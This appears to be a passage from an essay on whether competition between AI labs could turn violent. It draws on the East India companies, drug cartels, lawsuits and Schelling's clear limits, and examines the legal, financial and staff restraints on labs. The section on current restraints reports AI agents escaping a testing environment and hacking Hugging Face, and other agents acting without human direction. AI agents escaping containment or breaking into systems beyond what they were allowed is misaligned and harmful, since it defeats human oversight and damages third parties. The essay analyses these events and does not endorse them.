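Comparing the same companies in different places is more informative. The East India companies captured each other's ships in Asia but sold their cargoes at ordinary auctions in Europe. The fur companies' managers exchanged letters about a deal while their men fought in the interior. In both cases, the owners and the rivalry stayed the same from place to place, but the authorities differed. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the places also differed in what there was to capture, and London and Amsterdam had no spice islands.

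The violent companies also competed for things that force could secure, such as an island, a canyon or a food supply. A research lead is harder to take by force. A lab that destroyed a rival's data centre would delay the rival but not acquire its researchers' skill.

### What illegal drug markets add

Dealers in illegal drugs can't ask a court to enforce a contract or protect their territory. The economist Steven Levitt and the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh studied the accounts of one American drug gang and estimated in 2000 that its members had about a 7% chance of dying each year. Fighting frightened customers away. During gang wars, the price of the drugs and the quantity sold each fell by 20–30%, which would reduce revenue by 36–51%.

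To measure how the size of the prize affects violence, researchers need it to change while the law stays the same. Juan Camilo Castillo, Daniel Mejía and Pascual Restrepo (2020) used seizures of cocaine in Colombia, which made it scarcer in Mexico. Users keep buying when the price rises, so a shortage can increase what traffickers earn. For example, if they sell 10% less cocaine at a 20% higher price, their revenue rises by 8%. The shortages increased violence, especially where several cartels were competing, and could explain 10–14% of the rise in Mexican violence between 2006 and 2009.

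The effect of losing access to the law is harder to isolate. Ariaster Chimeli and Rodrigo Soares found in 2017 that after Brazil restricted and then banned the mahogany trade, violence rose in the areas where mahogany grows. But a ban can also change prices and attract more violent traders. Evelina Gavrilova and colleagues estimated in 2019 that medical marijuana laws reduced violent crime by about 13% in US states bordering Mexico. Those laws gave sellers legal protection, but they also took customers from the cartels, which reduced the profits worth fighting over.

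A crude comparison suggests that courts matter more than the size of the prize. RAND estimated that Americans spent nearly $150 billion on cannabis, cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine in 2016. They spent about $330 billion on prescription drugs from pharmacies that year, and the companies that made those drugs fought each other with lawsuits rather than violence. But a lack of courts does not always lead to violence. The drug-policy researcher Peter Reuter has pointed out that many illegal drug markets are fairly peaceful. A larger prize seems to make violence worse where nobody enforces agreements, but to have little such effect where courts work.

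### Large contests that stayed peaceful

Some lawful contests have had prizes far larger than a gang's territory. Apple and Samsung fought over smartphones in courts around the world, and in 2012 an American jury awarded Apple more than $1 billion. Apple kept buying parts from Samsung throughout, and they settled in 2018. Boeing and Airbus have competed for decades to sell airliners, and their governments argued about subsidies at the World Trade Organization for about 17 years before agreeing to a truce. In 2000, companies bid a total of £22.5 billion for five British mobile phone licences, and the losing bidders accepted the result.

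In all these contests, the losers kept their property and could compete again, and the winners remained subject to the law. The contests are therefore good evidence that a race for the AI market could stay peaceful, even if the market were worth trillions. But they are little help in predicting a race whose winner could become a singleton, because no company has ever competed for that.

### What restrains AI companies now

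Criminal law is probably the strongest restraint on violence between labs, because it threatens managers personally. It is weaker against covert attacks and attacks that nobody ordered. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that such agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". Prosecutors usually have to prove intent, so a lab that did order an attack might try to pass it off as an accident. In civil cases, California law bars the defense that an AI acted on its own.

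Civil liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Anthropic acknowledged in a November securities filing that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe, Athrappully reports. Some penalties are also far below what the companies could afford. California's 2025 law on frontier AI safety sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, which is less than a millionth of Anthropic's expected value.

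A court can order a company to stop without imposing a penalty as large as the prize for winning. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The case relies on California's unfair competition law, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The nonprofits want the judge to forbid each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current one. Such an order would apply to all five companies, but other companies and labs in China could continue. As of mid-November, the case had changed nothing.

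Other suits target only OpenAI. Florida sued in June and asked the court in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The timing suggests that legal pressure may have contributed to the pause, but does not prove it. OpenAI's spokesperson also asked for policies that apply to the whole industry, as a firm afraid of slowing down alone would be expected to do.

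AI companies can also use the courts to avoid scrutiny. SpaceX's AI division is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling could undermine disclosure laws across the country. If labs disclosed less, the authorities would be less likely to catch them breaking a limit.

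Antitrust law could stop a leader from buying its rivals, but it is slow. The US government sued Google over its search business in October 2020, won a ruling that Google had an illegal monopoly in August 2024, and got an order on remedies in September 2025. The lead in AI can change several times in five years. Antitrust law can also hinder peace, because it makes labs wary of agreeing on limits and might block the kind of merger that ended the fur companies' fighting.

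Labs also share investors and suppliers. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and would lose money if one lab seriously damaged the other. Nvidia also sells chips to many competing labs, so it has reason to refuse to supply a lab that attacked another.

Employees can resist too, but the VOC's history shows how a company can get around them. Several senior officials opposed Coen's harsh trade policy. Steven van der Hagen, the governor of Ambon, warned against it but carried out his orders. The critics went home one by one, and none remained in Asia by the time Coen attacked the Banda Islands. Not all of them would have opposed that war, but after they left, no one was there to argue with him about how he fought it.

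An AI researcher can reach a journalist or a regulator within minutes, and California's 2025 law protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. But staff do not always use their power to restrain a company. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

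### Schelling on clear limits

Rivals sometimes keep to limits that nobody enforces. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who can't negotiate can still coordinate on whatever stands out to all of them. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon.

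Schelling thought that limits in war work similarly. The main powers in the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield, although they had plenty of it. "No gas" is easier to recognise as a rule than "a little gas", which invites arguments about how much, where and against whom. Each side holds back as long as it expects the other to, and both can see when someone has crossed the line. Crossing it is also risky because nobody knows where the fighting would stop next.

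The Anglo-Dutch treaty of 1619 shows what can happen when part of a limit is unclear. It set out plainly how the companies would divide the spices, but not who could try their employees. The Dutch believed each company could try anyone at the posts it held, while the English believed only a joint council could try the other company's people. The VOC relied on the Dutch reading when it tried the English company's employees at Amboyna.

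A rule against attacking people or data centres, or breaking into a rival's computers, would set a clear limit for AI companies. A rule against racing recklessly would not, because every lab can believe that it is being careful. The freeze that the nonprofits want falls somewhere in between. Each company's best current model is an obvious stopping point, but labs could argue over whether a new model is more capable if it is better at some things and worse at others.

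Even the rule against break-ins has become less clear since the attack on Hugging Face. If a rival's agents enter a lab's systems, the lab may not be able to tell whether somebody sent them, so it could retaliate for an accident or excuse an attack. A rule that made each lab responsible for everything its agents did would be easier to apply, because nobody would have to establish intent.

### What a decisive lead would weaken

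Unwritten limits would probably fail first. They depend on each side needing the other's restraint, and a leader that expected to win for good would no longer need it. Its rivals might also stop holding back if they thought they had only one chance left to catch up. Fines would do little to deter a laggard that was about to become worthless, and antitrust cases would probably end too late.

Investors and suppliers would keep their influence as long as the leader needed their money and chips, and employees would keep theirs as long as the leader's work required people.

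Criminal law and court orders should last longer, because a government can arrest a lab's managers and cut off its electricity. A leading lab might eventually become too powerful for that, but a government could also choose not to act. England and the Dutch Republic gave their East India companies monopolies because they wanted the trade for themselves, and the Dutch company kept its charter after Amboyna. Hindustan Times reports that the Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale because it fears losing ground to China. A government with that fear might protect a leading lab long before the lab could defy it.
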